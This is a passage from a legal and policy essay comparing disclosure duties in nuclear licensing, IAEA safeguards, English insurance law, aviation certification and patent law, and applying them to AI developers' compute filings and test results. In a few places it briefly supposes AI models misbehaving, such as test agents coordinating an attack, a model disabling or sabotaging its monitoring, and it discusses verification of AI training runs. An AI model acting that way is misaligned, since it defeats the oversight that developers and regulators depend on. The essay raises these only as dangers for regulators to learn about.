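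The Commission considered a fact material if a reasonable member of its staff should consider it in doing their job. Nobody had to show that an official had relied on the false statement or that the truth would have changed the decision, so the geological fault was material even though it was inactive. The Coalition wanted an even lower threshold, based on what an ordinary citizen would consider important, but the licensing board had chosen the standard of a technical expert.

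The Commission treated opinions more leniently than statements of fact, for which VEPCO's sincerity could only reduce the penalty. It cleared VEPCO of two charges about a consultant's opinion because he sincerely held it and had based it on investigations that were not negligent. California's good-faith exception treats statements about catastrophic risk in much the same way.

The court did not have to test the company's innocence because the parties agreed on it. The Justice Department considered a prosecution under Section 1001, the general false-statements law, but a May 1977 memorandum recommended against one. The Fourth Circuit refused to add this memorandum to the record because the Commission had never seen it. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Memo Says Utility, U.S. Covered Up Fault Line's Existence*, a Justice Department memo said that the company and regulatory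 staff had covered up their knowledge of the faulting in 1973. The legal rule doesn't depend on whether that is true, but the case is a less certain example of an honest mistake than the judgment suggests.

### A small fine and an intact permit

The licensing board found 12 false statements and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $60,000 in total. It also ordered VEPCO to issue a policy statement on its reporting duties, review its management and examine its contracts with outside experts. It barred the company from passing the fine on to its customers. On appeal, the Commission upheld seven of the 19 charges and set the penalty at $32,500. Its staff had asked for $90,000, according to the campaign group POGO.

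VEPCO kept its construction permits. The board gave three reasons: the fault was inactive, the public would need the electricity, and nobody had found a deliberate plan to deceive. An article in the Environmental Law Reporter called these reasons weak. Regulators require early reports so that they can assess a hazard for themselves, and a company that withholds a report defeats that purpose whatever the hazard turns out to be. The article suggested that the real obstacle to revoking the permits was the $600 million VEPCO had already invested at the site.

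That criticism is fair on deterrence. The $32,500 penalty was tiny compared with the investment, and a temporary suspension would have cost the company far more. But stopping construction over a geological fault that experts considered safe would also have hurt electricity customers. As in the Facebook merger, the authority fined the company for its filing but did not reverse the decision. The NRC has since twice renewed the operating licences of the two reactors at North Anna, which now run to 2058 and 2060, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC Renews North Anna Operating Licenses for a Second Time*.

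### Why the Commission wrote a new rule

For the next decade the NRC used the phrase "material false statement" for both lies and honest mistakes. In December 1987 it approved a clearer rule. The Commission's secretary circulated the decision with a draft of the public notice explaining it (Chilk, 1987, *Staff Requirements*).

The Commission acknowledged in the notice that most people hear "material false statement" as an accusation of lying. It worried that some people would withhold information for fear of that label. A few commenters wanted to keep the label for all errors because the stigma gave companies a reason to be careful. The Commission disagreed and reserved it for egregious cases involving some element of intent. It could still penalise other errors but no longer had to call them false statements.

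The new rule also had a firmer legal basis. The NRC conceded in the notice that the Atomic Energy Act, read literally, might cover false statements only in licence applications and in answers the agency had requested. It therefore based the rule on its wider powers to license and regulate. Section 186 also permits revocation for breaking any NRC regulation, so a company could still lose its licence for breaching the new rule.

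The first half of the NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires the information an applicant or licensee gives the Commission, and the records it must keep by law, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". This requirement doesn't mention knowledge or negligence, so an innocent error can breach it.

### The duty to volunteer

The second half of § 50.9 requires companies to volunteer certain information, even if no form or question has asked for it. Once a company has recognised that a piece of information matters significantly for public health, public safety or national security, it must notify the head of the NRC's regional office within two working days.

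The Commission took the reasoning for the new duty from its North Anna decision, where it had said that no set of regulations could anticipate every danger. Since that decision, it had written specific reporting rules for many kinds of events and defects. The new duty covers only what no other reporting rule covers.

Utilities and other commenters objected that "significant" was undefined and that cautious companies would overwhelm the NRC with paperwork. The NRC responded by tying the duty in § 50.9 to the company's own judgement, so a company breaks it only if it has recognised that information is significant for safety and fails to pass it on. The older standard of materiality had required companies to predict what regulators would consider important.

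The notification duty is easier to follow but also narrower. It might not have covered the engineer at North Anna, who heard about the fault without understanding its importance. VEPCO's later claim that no faulting was known would still have breached the accuracy requirement. A company can also avoid the notification duty by leaving results unanalysed, because it then can't recognise their significance.

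The Commission thought outward signs would make it difficult to feign ignorance. An investigator could check, for example, whether managers called an urgent meeting or changed their procedures in response. In the Cruise case, a lawyer's message calling the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly" would have been hard to explain away.

The duty also covers only information that matters for the activity the NRC regulates, and it binds only licensees and applicants. James Lieberman petitioned the NRC to make everyone who seeks its approval provide complete and accurate information, and the NRC agreed in *Requirement To Submit Complete and Accurate Information* (2015) that the issue had merit. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2019. Lieberman complained to the RadWaste Monitor that companies seeking approval for technical reports, which several plants may then rely on, would have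 a moral obligation to avoid careless errors but no legal one.

### How the NRC treats honest mistakes

The accuracy requirement has no exception for honest errors, so their consequences depend largely on how the NRC enforces it, which its enforcement policy explains in detail. Chairman Wright voted for a revised draft of the policy in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, and Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) reports that the Commission approved the changes. The revision took effect on 27 February 2026. The NRC's notice (2026) does not list the treatment of inaccurate information among the changes.

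| Situation | Normal response |
|---|---|
| The company promptly finds and corrects an error before the NRC relies on the information or questions it | No enforcement action |
| The error comes to light after the NRC has relied on the information or questioned it | Some enforcement action, even if the company corrects it |
| The information was accurate at first, but new knowledge proves it wrong | No citation, provided the company corrected it when the new knowledge became available |
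| The company knows that uncorrected information is significant and says nothing | A possible separate citation for the silence |
| In a serious case, the failure casts doubt on the company's trustworthiness | Possible changes to the licence, suspension or revocation |

The policy gives companies a strong reason to search for their own mistakes, because they get the best outcome only if they correct a figure before an official relies on it or asks about it. California and New York make corrections to incident reports optional and offer no comparable reward. A drawback of the NRC's approach is that two companies can make the same error with the same care and be treated differently because an official happened to read one file sooner.

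Officials also grade violations by severity. Under the 1987 scheme that Chilk circulated, a violation could reach the second-highest level if the company had shown "careless disregard", which the Commission understood as recklessness and not mere negligence. It could also reach that level if accurate information would probably have led the NRC to a different regulatory position. An innocent error with large consequences could therefore be graded as severely as a reckless one.

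The policy is more lenient about spoken mistakes. The NRC normally takes no action over an inaccurate remark unless the speaker was at least reckless or was a company official discussing something significant. The company loses much of that protection if the NRC sends it a transcript or summary of the meeting and nobody corrects the mistake. If the policy had applied to Cruise's briefings, it would have given the company's managers little protection, because the dragging was plainly significant.

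All this is a statement of policy, and the Commission may depart from it, so a company that reports its own error has a good chance of leniency but no right to it.

### Correct and complete declarations between states

Governments also file nuclear declarations. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations. A declaration is correct if the declared items match what is there, and complete if it includes everything it should.

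Inspectors can test correctness with simple accounting:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 110 left. If inspectors measure 109.8, 0.2 kilograms are unaccounted for. No scale is perfect, so the IAEA expects small differences and investigates those too large for measurement error to explain.

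Inspectors cannot use the formula to find an undeclared laboratory. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to the ones they had been visiting. The IAEA's governing board then confirmed that inspectors should verify that states' declarations are complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement, requires states that accept it to declare much more, including some research that involves no nuclear material. It also gives inspectors wider access, and they can take environmental samples, such as dust swabs, that may reveal undeclared work.

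### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea's Additional Protocol came into force in February 2004. That August, while making its first declarations under the protocol, the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced about 200 milligrams, enriched to about 10% on average and 77% at most. The IAEA also established that scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982. South Korea had not reported either activity at the time, though both can produce material for a bomb.

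The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. Even if that was true, the treaty obligations belonged to the state, and the scientists worked for a state institute. The position is similar to VEPCO's, in that the organisation was held responsible for not disclosing facts that people inside it knew.

The quantities were minute. The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb, more than 10,000 times what the Korean scientists had separated. But the agency's director general reported in November 2004 that the nature of the experiments and the failure to report them were a matter of "serious concern". The governing board agreed, and also noted that the quantities were small, that there was no sign the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had cooperated.

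The IAEA's board did not formally find South Korea in "non-compliance", a finding that under the agency's statute leads to a report to the UN Security Council. Earlier in 2004 it had made that finding against Libya, which had also come forward and cooperated but had admitted to pursuing nuclear weapons. The IAEA's rules do not define non-compliance precisely, so the board can consider scale and motive.

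Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, later argued that the board should have reported South Korea to the Security Council. He worried that states would come to expect leniency for undeclared work if they cooperated once someone found it. The board's approach has some merit, because a government that expects to be reported for every old laboratory experiment has less reason to admit to one. But South Korea is a close ally of the United States, and without a stated test outsiders can't easily tell whether the board based its decision on the omission itself or on which country was responsible.

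South Korea had to supply the missing information and accept further inspections. It saw no further real benefit until 2008, when the IAEA concluded that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

### Declaring chips and training runs to other countries

Proposals for international AI agreements borrow heavily from this system. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extreme danger. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold for notifying the European Commission. It would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under monitoring. States would have to locate their AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were among the leading AI chips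 of 2023, into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor.

A state would therefore file two kinds of declaration, one for its chip inventory and one for its training runs. Inspectors can check chips much as they check a uranium stock, but they can't check a past training run that way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and elsewhere, proposes combining security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and information from staff, including whistleblowers. If one method fails, another may still catch the problem. But according to the report, engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these devices.

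Chip accounting alone could easily miss an innocent miscount. The 35,000 chips from the first section, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, could perform at most about 3 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. A declared total of 9 × 10^25 would imply 30% utilisation, and a true total of 1.15 × 10^26 would imply 38%. Both are plausible, so the totals would not reveal the error. However, if the forgotten stage ran after those 100 days at 30% utilisation, the chips would have been busy for about another 28 days. Monitors that record when chips are working could detect this extra time, even if they could not identify the work.

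Both proposals focus on detecting secret projects and contain much less on what should follow an honest mistake. The draft agreement relies on inspections and consultation when one state doubts another's account, and it has nothing like the NRC's graded scheme. A government that learned a company had miscounted would have to decide whether to admit the error to rivals who might suspect a lie. The Korean case offers only limited reassurance about how those rivals would respond.

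### The two problems under nuclear rules

Suppose an AI law copied § 50.9, and the developer in Problem A filed a total of 90% of the threshold with an application or registration when the true figure was 115%. The filing would breach the accuracy requirement even though the developer took care, because nuclear law doesn't require fault. If the developer found the missing stage and corrected the total before the regulator relied on it or asked about it, the regulator would normally take no enforcement action.

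If the regulator has already treated the model as exempt, however, it would normally take some action. The violation might rank high on the severity scale, since the correct total would have led to a different regulatory position. Revocation would be legally possible but hard to justify for a developer that corrected its own innocent error. If somebody found the missing stage and recognised its importance for safety, the two-day deadline would apply. Keeping quiet after that would be evidence that the developer could not be trusted, even if the original mistake was excusable.

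A rule modelled on § 50.9 would not bind a developer that filed nothing because it believed its model was below the threshold, since that developer would be neither an applicant nor a licensee. To cover such a developer, an AI law would have to impose the duty on everyone near the threshold, or require developers to file a compute total even when they think they are exempt.

The same mistake would have harsher consequences under the draft international agreement. At the agreement's upper limit, the developer would have declared 9 × 10^23 FLOP when the true total was 1.15 × 10^24. It would already have completed a prohibited training run, which correcting the declaration could not undo. Its government would have filed the false declaration and would have to explain it to the other parties.

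In Problem B, § 50.9 would require the developer to disclose the alarming result if it had recognised a significant danger to the public. It could not wait until it was asked or until the next quarterly report. Unlike Europe's incident-reporting duty, this duty would cover a failed test that had hurt nobody. The developer's best argument for silence would be that it honestly considered the result unimportant, but its staff's emails might well refute that.

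## Insurance law: from avoidance for innocent silence to proportionate remedies

English judges required anyone buying insurance to volunteer every fact that mattered to the risk. This duty was wider than the one American regulators imposed two centuries later on nuclear licensees, who had to report significant information unasked. If a customer left out a fact that mattered, even innocently, the insurer could treat the policy as if it had never existed. Britain has now replaced that rule with a mild duty for consumers and a stricter one for businesses.

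### The governor of Fort Marlborough

The duty goes back to *Carter v Boehm*, which Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, decided in 1766. Roger Carter governed Fort Marlborough, an East India Company trading post on Sumatra, and kept about £20,000 of his own goods there. In September 1759, with Britain and France at war, he wrote to his brother in London asking him to insure the goods against a European enemy taking the fort. (The law report swaps the brothers' names. The version here follows the historian Robin Pearson, in *Carter v Boehm*.)

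The letter took about seven months to arrive. On 9 May 1760 the underwriter Charles Boehm insured £10,000 of the goods, apparently at a 4% premium, according to the judgment reprinted in *The History of Insurance*. Nobody involved in London knew that the French had captured the fort the month before.

Boehm refused to pay. Carter had told the Company that the fort could not withstand a French attack. He had also told his brother that he was more afraid of an attack than before, and that the French seemed to have planned one the previous year. Boehm had seen none of this, and his lawyers argued that an insurer has a right to know as much as the customer does.

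### Mansfield's rule and its limits

Mansfield justified the duty of disclosure by noting that the facts that determine the chance of a loss "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only". The underwriter therefore has to trust the customer's account when he sets the price. If the account omits something important, he ends up covering a different risk from the one he agreed to cover. This is true whether the customer hid the fact or forgot it, so even an innocent omission made the policy void. Mansfield's aim was to undo a bargain that the insurer had never meant to make, not to punish the customer. The duty also bound insurers, so one who insured a ship that he privately knew had arrived safely would have to return the premium.

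But Carter won, because Mansfield did not accept that customers had to disclose everything. *French attack heralds hallmark of British law* (Tilley, 2016) quotes the limits he set. A customer need not mention what the underwriter knows, ought to know, "takes upon himself the knowledge of" or waives being told. Either side may also stay silent about matters that both can judge for themselves.

The fort's weakness was well known to people familiar with the Company's affairs, and Boehm could judge French naval strength better from London than Carter could from Sumatra. Boehm also knew that he was insuring the governor, who must have had some reason to worry and whose official duties prevented him from describing the defences. Boehm signed without asking a question. If an insurer could do that and later refuse to pay because the insured had stayed silent, it could collect premiums on policies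 it never expected to honour, and the rule would become "an instrument of fraud".

This reasoning is least convincing when applied to the earlier French plan. Carter had learned of the plan from a Company agent's letter. According to Pearson, the letter alarmed Carter and his council into preparing a defence. Carter sent a copy to London for a secret committee of the Company's directors, so Boehm could hardly have known about the plan. The jury still thought that leaving the plan out did not change the risk, and Mansfield accepted that. Boehm might have learned of it if he had asked Carter's brother.

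### The 1906 Act

Parliament later codified these principles in the *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, and the courts applied them to other kinds of insurance. Section 18 required customers to disclose "every material circumstance" that they knew, or ought to have known in the ordinary course of business. A circumstance was material if it would influence a prudent insurer in setting the premium or deciding whether to accept the risk, even if it would not be decisive.

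The Act kept versions of Mansfield's exceptions, but avoidance was the only remedy. The courts later required the insurer to show that it would have refused the policy or offered different terms if it had known the truth. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend legal reforms, explain in *Insurance Contract Law* (2014) that a party to most other commercial contracts must not misrepresent facts but has no duty to volunteer them. Even in insurance, the duty ended when the contract began and returned only when the customer changed or renewed it.

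The rule could be harsh on ordinary people. In 1975 the Court of Appeal let an insurer refuse a £311 claim for lost or stolen jewellery because the policyholder had not mentioned her husband's convictions for dishonesty, even though the insurer had not asked about them.

### Why reformers objected

Under the 1906 Act, customers had to work out what would influence a hypothetical insurer, with little guidance. Large companies did not know which of their thousands of employees had knowledge that counted. Some protected themselves by sending the insurer huge amounts of unsorted information, which the commissions call "data dumps". The insurer could sell the policy without asking any questions and then look for omissions after a claim.

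Avoidance made this worse because it was all or nothing. An insurer that would have charged slightly more if it had known the truth could refuse the whole claim. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission found that insurers rarely refused claims completely, but could use the threat of refusal to negotiate smaller payments.

Their evidence on how often this happened is mixed. Mactavish, a research firm, interviewed around 400 large organisations and found that disputes had arisen in 45% of significant claims and taken almost three years on average to resolve, but non-disclosure was only the fourth most common reason. A survey by Airmic, the association for corporate insurance buyers, is more relevant. In 2010, 31% of participants reported that an insurer had raised non-disclosure against them in the previous five years, though only 5% had gone to court over it. Airmic's members had an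 interest in reform, but many insurers supported it too, and 80% of respondents to the commissions' consultation agreed that the law needed to change.

### Consumers only have to answer carefully

The commissions dealt with consumers first. Their 2009 report, *Consumer Insurance Law*, found that most consumers did not know they had to volunteer information. Those who did know usually had little idea what an insurer would consider relevant.

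The *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012*, in force since April 2013, therefore abolished the consumer's duty to volunteer information. Consumers need only take "reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation", and those who take such care but still give a wrong answer keep full cover. Whether care was reasonable depends partly on how clear and specific the insurer's questions were, so an insurer that asks a vague question may have to accept a poor answer. A half-truth can still count as a misrepresentation under the Act, as CMS's *Consumer Insurance Act 2012* (2023) points out.

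The Act changed practice less than it changed the law. According to CILA's *The Duty of Fair Presentation* (2024), a guide for loss adjusters, it largely adopted what the market was already doing. Australia and New Zealand have since passed similar rules.

### Businesses must make a fair presentation

The *Insurance Act 2015*, in force since August 2016, kept the requirement that businesses volunteer information to insurers. A business can meet this duty by disclosing every material circumstance it knows or ought to know. Failing that, it can give enough information to put a prudent insurer "on notice" that it needs to ask more.

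Suppose a factory had a fire last year. Its owner could describe the causes and damage in full, or tell the insurer that a fire had stopped production for a week and offer the investigator's report. If the insurer does not ask for the report, it cannot later complain that the owner left out information the report contained. Mentioning only "a minor operational event" would not be enough.

In either case, the business must present the information in a way that is reasonably clear and accessible. According to the official notes to the Act, this rules out data dumps and presentations that are too brief or cryptic. An earlier case, *CTI v Oceanus* (1984), shows why a complete file may not help. Brokers insuring shipping containers gave the underwriter a badly wrong summary of past claims, along with a thick file from which he could have worked out the correct rates. The court held that he could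 rely on the summary. An insurer may assume a summary is fair, though it can't ignore obvious gaps.

Under the 2015 Act, a company counts as knowing whatever its senior managers or the people arranging its insurance know. It also ought to know anything a reasonable search would have revealed, including information held by outsiders. A manager who suspects a problem and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing of it. This test is narrower than the one in the North Anna case, where the licensing board treated the power company as knowing whatever its employees had learned. Under the Act, a fact known only to a junior engineer matters if a reasonable search would have found it.

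Statements of fact are riskier than omissions because they must be substantially correct, and a careful search is no defence if they are not. Statements of expectation or belief need only be made in good faith.

### The remedies, step by step

The insurer has a remedy for a breach only if it proves that, without the breach, it would have refused the policy or offered different terms. If it also proves that the breach was deliberate or reckless, meaning that the business knew it was breaking the duty or did not care, the insurer may avoid the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium.

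For every other breach, whether innocent or careless, the remedy depends on the contract that the insurer would otherwise have made.

| What the insurer would have done | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Refused the policy | Avoid it and refuse all claims, but return the premium |
| Accepted the risk on different terms, apart from the premium | Treat the policy as if it contained those terms |
| Charged a higher premium | Reduce each claim in proportion |

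The last two remedies can apply together. The formula for the reduction is:

payment = claim × premium charged ÷ premium the insurer would have charged

If the insurer charged a £6,000 premium but would have charged £10,000 with proper disclosure, it pays 60% of the claim, or £60,000 on a £100,000 claim. Under the 1906 Act, it could have returned the £6,000 and paid nothing.

The business innocently underpaid by £4,000 but loses £40,000, because £6,000 would have bought only 60% of the cover at the correct price. If insurers could deduct only the missing £4,000, customers who understated their risk would pay the full price only when they had a loss.

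The terms an insurer would have set had it known the undisclosed facts can still defeat a claim entirely. If the insurer would have excluded fire damage, it owes nothing for a fire but must pay in full for a flood. The insurer must prove what it would have done, which is easier for ordinary shops and warehouses than for unusual risks that have no standard price.

Businesses and insurers can agree to different rules, including avoidance for any breach. The insurer must make such a term clear and draw it to the customer's attention before the contract is made.

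### What an AI regulator could borrow

The rules on presentation transfer well to AI filings. A data dump is as useless to a regulator as to an underwriter, and requiring a reasonable search would stop a developer from relying on the ignorance of whoever filled in the form. The lenient treatment of beliefs transfers less well. A developer's sincere belief that its model is harmless should not satisfy a safety regulator if the developer has not tested the model. California and New York therefore require statements of such beliefs to be reasonable as well as honest.

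Proportionate reduction has no direct equivalent in AI regulation, because a regulator doesn't price a contract and can't grant 60% of a permission. But the regulator can ask what it would have decided with accurate information. If it would have allowed the model with extra safeguards, it can impose those safeguards now. If it would have refused, it has good reason to withdraw the permission.

Avoidance of an insurance policy cancels a bargain between two parties, but a permission also affects other people. Avoiding a clearance could hurt customers who had relied on it, and would protect the public no better than revoking it from now on. Insurance law already makes some allowance for outsiders. Motor insurers must generally compensate accident victims even if the driver breached the policy, and where the law lets insurers avoid the policy, they usually still have to pay through an industry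 scheme.

Protecting third parties can also justify harsher action than an insurer would need. A regulator may have to stop a dangerous model immediately, even if the developer's mistake was innocent. Because it depends on accurate filings from everyone, it also has reason to penalise some false statements that would not have changed its decision, as the nuclear regulator did at North Anna.

Mansfield's rule on waiver is a poor fit for the same reason. Boehm risked his own money when he failed to ask a question, but if an official asks too narrow a question, the public bears the risk. A regulator can compel answers, though, so the 2012 Act's expectation that the recipient should ask is more reasonable for a regulator than for Boehm. But a regulator may not know what to ask, because insurers can learn from thousands of earlier claims and no regulator has a comparable record for frontier models.

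### The wrong total and the undisclosed test

Suppose the developer in Problem A buys liability insurance for its business in Britain and gives the insurer its mistaken compute total. If a prudent insurer would consider the error material, the statement is a breach even though the developer took care. With the premiums in the example above, the insurer would pay 60% of any claim. If the insurer would have offered the same terms had it known the correct total, it would have to pay in full.

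An AI law with similar remedies would leave the developer's permission in place unless the regulator would have refused it had it known the correct total. Under a rule like the one for consumers, the developer would not have breached its disclosure duty, especially if the form asked for "training compute" without mentioning reinforcement learning. Either way, the developer would have to meet whatever duties apply above the threshold.

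Insurance law is less helpful once someone finds the missing stage. A business can correct its presentation before the contract begins, but afterwards it generally has no duty to correct it until renewal, so an AI law would need a separate duty to update filings.

In Problem B, a developer under the consumer rule could keep the alarming result to itself unless its silence made one of its answers misleading. The business rule would require disclosure if the result would matter to a prudent insurer and either senior managers knew of it or a reasonable search would have found it. The developer could disclose it by telling the insurer that the model had done alarmingly well in a hacking test and offering the full report.

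If the developer knew that it had to disclose the result and hid it, an insurer that would have acted differently could avoid the policy and keep the premium. If the developer honestly thought the result was unimportant, the proportionate remedies would apply. It might not need to disclose the result at all if the insurer had asked only about tests in the past year and this one was older, because a limited question can waive disclosure of information outside its scope. If the result arrived the day after a one-year policy began, the developer could generally stay silent until renewal.

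## Should developers have to volunteer what no one asked for?

British insurance law requires consumers only to answer questions carefully, but it requires businesses to volunteer important facts. A legislature writing rules for AI developers could adopt either approach, or a duty that covers only what certain senior people know. Its choice would determine whether the developer in Problem B must report an alarming test result that no form covers.

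### Three positions

Under a duty to answer, a developer must reply truthfully and completely to specific questions, and officials are responsible for asking the right ones. The main attraction is that a company can tell when it has complied. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* can help AI regulators choose good questions, because it sorts the information they need about in-house models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A list like this makes a duty to answer more useful, though it doesn't rule out a wider duty to volunteer information.

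A general duty to volunteer would cover every material fact, whoever in the company knew it. Lord Mansfield argued for such a duty in insurance because one side has the facts and the other has to rely on them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). They cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, even as companies formally complied with the rules. They want developers to document how they deal with risks and why they accept particular trade-offs. However, a duty to document would not by itself make developers volunteer anything, since a company could describe a danger thoroughly in its own files and never send them to anyone.

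The third option is a limited duty, under which named officers must report the material facts they know and a company that promptly corrects an error is protected from punishment. The NRC's § 50.9 and its enforcement policy together come close to this. In AI, parts of the idea exist separately. According to Pao and colleagues, Connecticut's S.B. 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk. The summary does not go to a regulator, but officers who receive it would find it hard to claim they did not know about the reported risks.

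Google DeepMind's safety framework includes a voluntary version of this duty. If a model reaches a "critical capability level" that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework 50% for information sharing because of vague words like "may" and "aim to". A statute could keep the trigger and make the sharing mandatory.

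### Dangers nobody thought to ask about

Officials can ask only about dangers that somebody has imagined, and developers will often see a new kind of behaviour first. Officials writing a form in 2025 would probably not have thought to ask whether a developer's test agents had set up a message board to coordinate an attack.

A regulator could add a final question asking for anything else it ought to know. That would turn a duty to answer into something close to a duty to volunteer information, but only for developers that receive the form, and only when they answer it.

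Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much can depend on a fact that officials don't know to ask about. The aircraft had flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. One group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards, and a separate group, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots needed.

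The evaluators initially understood that MCAS worked only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre. Boeing later extended it to much lower speeds, including those just after take-off. Two of the company's technical pilots learned of the change but did not tell the evaluators. According to the official account quoted in The Gate's *Boeing Charged With 737 MAX Airplane Fraud Conspiracy*, the evaluators then deleted all information about MCAS from their final report in July 2017, and American airlines' manuals and training materials left it out too. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to repeatedly force down the noses of two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

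Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the evaluators, and the company agreed in January 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Prosecutors deferred the charge in return for reforms. In May 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme, and the company later signed a $1.1 billion non-prosecution deal, according to California Insider's *Boeing Signs $1.1 Billion Non-Prosecution Deal in 737 MAX Crash Case*. Only one of the two pilots stood trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022, so the account of the deceit rests largely on Boeing's own admissions.

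The case supports a duty to update more directly than a duty to volunteer. The evaluators' description of MCAS was accurate at first but went out of date, and Boeing let them keep relying on it. The Department of Justice (2021) recorded in the agreement that the pilots had used misleading statements and half-truths as well as omissions, and existing fraud law covered those. But better questions might not have helped, because evaluators who believed that MCAS did not operate at low speed had no reason to ask what it would do just after take-off.

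Other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change, but the information had not reached the people deciding on pilot training. A disclosure duty has to specify which officials receive the information, or require the agency to pass it on.

### What Congress required after the crashes

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 105 requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA "safety critical information". This includes the design and failure modes of any system, such as MCAS, that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

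The list also includes any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. This requirement is based on the severity of the outcome, whatever the cause, so it can cover a danger that the manufacturer has thought of but the FAA has not. Manufacturers must also disclose newly discovered information that would materially alter an earlier submission. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

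Congress thus chose something between a questionnaire and a general duty to disclose. A legislature regulating AI could do the same by listing the dangers it knows about, such as a model disabling its monitoring, and also requiring developers to report any other result they expect could lead to catastrophic harm.

### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

A developer that must disclose bad results may decide not to look for them. Suppose a safety test costs 2 and has a 10% chance of a finding whose disclosure would cost the developer 50, perhaps through a delayed release. The units could be millions of dollars. If the developer must disclose, its expected cost is:

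cost of the test + chance of a bad finding × cost of disclosing it = 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 7

If the developer may stay silent about the result, the test costs it 2. Suppose the test is also worth 4 to the developer for other reasons, such as finding ordinary bugs. The developer will run the test if silence is allowed, for a gain of 2, but not under a duty to disclose, because it would then expect to lose 3. A rule intended to give the regulator more information would then leave both the regulator and the developer with less.

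In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found that compulsory disclosure is better for information firms already have, because customers can use it. But firms gather more information when they can withhold bad news, and this effect can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure the better rule. The two rules work equally well if firms are strictly liable for harm, meaning they must pay for it even if they took care.

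Liability works less well when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose the danger in the example would cause harm of 200 unless it were found and disclosed. A strictly liable developer that skips the test expects to pay 10% of 200, or 20, so spending 7 on testing is worthwhile. If the developer has only 60 to lose, skipping the test costs it an expected 6, and it is better off not testing. Polinsky and Shavell's result is therefore not very reassuring about catastrophic risks.

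The usual answer is to require the test. The EU already requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, so a provider can't lawfully avoid bad news by skipping evaluations. The penalty must still be large enough to deter skipping. If the test has no other value to the developer and the regulator discovers half of all skipped tests, the fine has to exceed 14 for the expected fine to outweigh the test's expected cost of 7.

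However, a legislature can only require tests for dangers it has thought of, and an engineer trying something new may find others. Lowering the cost of disclosure encourages this kind of exploratory testing. If confidentiality and protection from fines reduced the cost of disclosing a finding from 50 to 10, the expected cost of the test would fall from 7 to 3. The developer in the example values the test at 4, so it would once again choose to run it.

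These figures are only illustrative. Developers also test models to find out what their products can do, and a company that wants to sell a capable model can't avoid learning about its capabilities. Disclosure duties are likely to most discourage tests with little commercial value, such as those that check whether a model would sabotage its monitoring.

### Whether developers would bury the regulator in paper

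A developer that fears punishment for omitting anything may send the regulator everything. This has long happened in American patent applications because everyone substantively involved owes the patent office a "duty of candour" and must disclose whatever they know to be material to whether the invention deserves a patent. If a court finds that an applicant deceived the office ("inequitable conduct"), it can make the whole patent unenforceable.

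In *Therasense v. Becton Dickinson* (2011), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, concluded that this system had gone badly wrong. It cited one estimate that 80% of patent infringement cases included allegations of inequitable conduct. Because the penalty was severe, lawyers flooded examiners with documents of marginal value, which made the important ones harder to find.

The case concerned test strips for measuring blood sugar. Abbott, the patent's owner, told the US patent office that readers of an earlier patent would think a protective membrane was necessary for testing whole blood. It had interpreted the same wording differently in statements to the European Patent Office, and did not show those statements to the American examiner. The trial court held the patent unenforceable.

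The Federal Circuit told the trial court to reconsider under a stricter test. The accuser must normally show that the patent office would have refused the patent claim if it had known the omitted fact, and that the applicant knew the fact was material and deliberately withheld it. Carelessness is not enough. The accuser does not have to meet the materiality requirement for egregious acts, such as filing a plainly false sworn statement. Four dissenting judges thought the new materiality test too narrow and preferred the patent office's own definition. In 2012 the trial court applied the stricter test and still held Abbott's patent unenforceable because of a deliberate omission.

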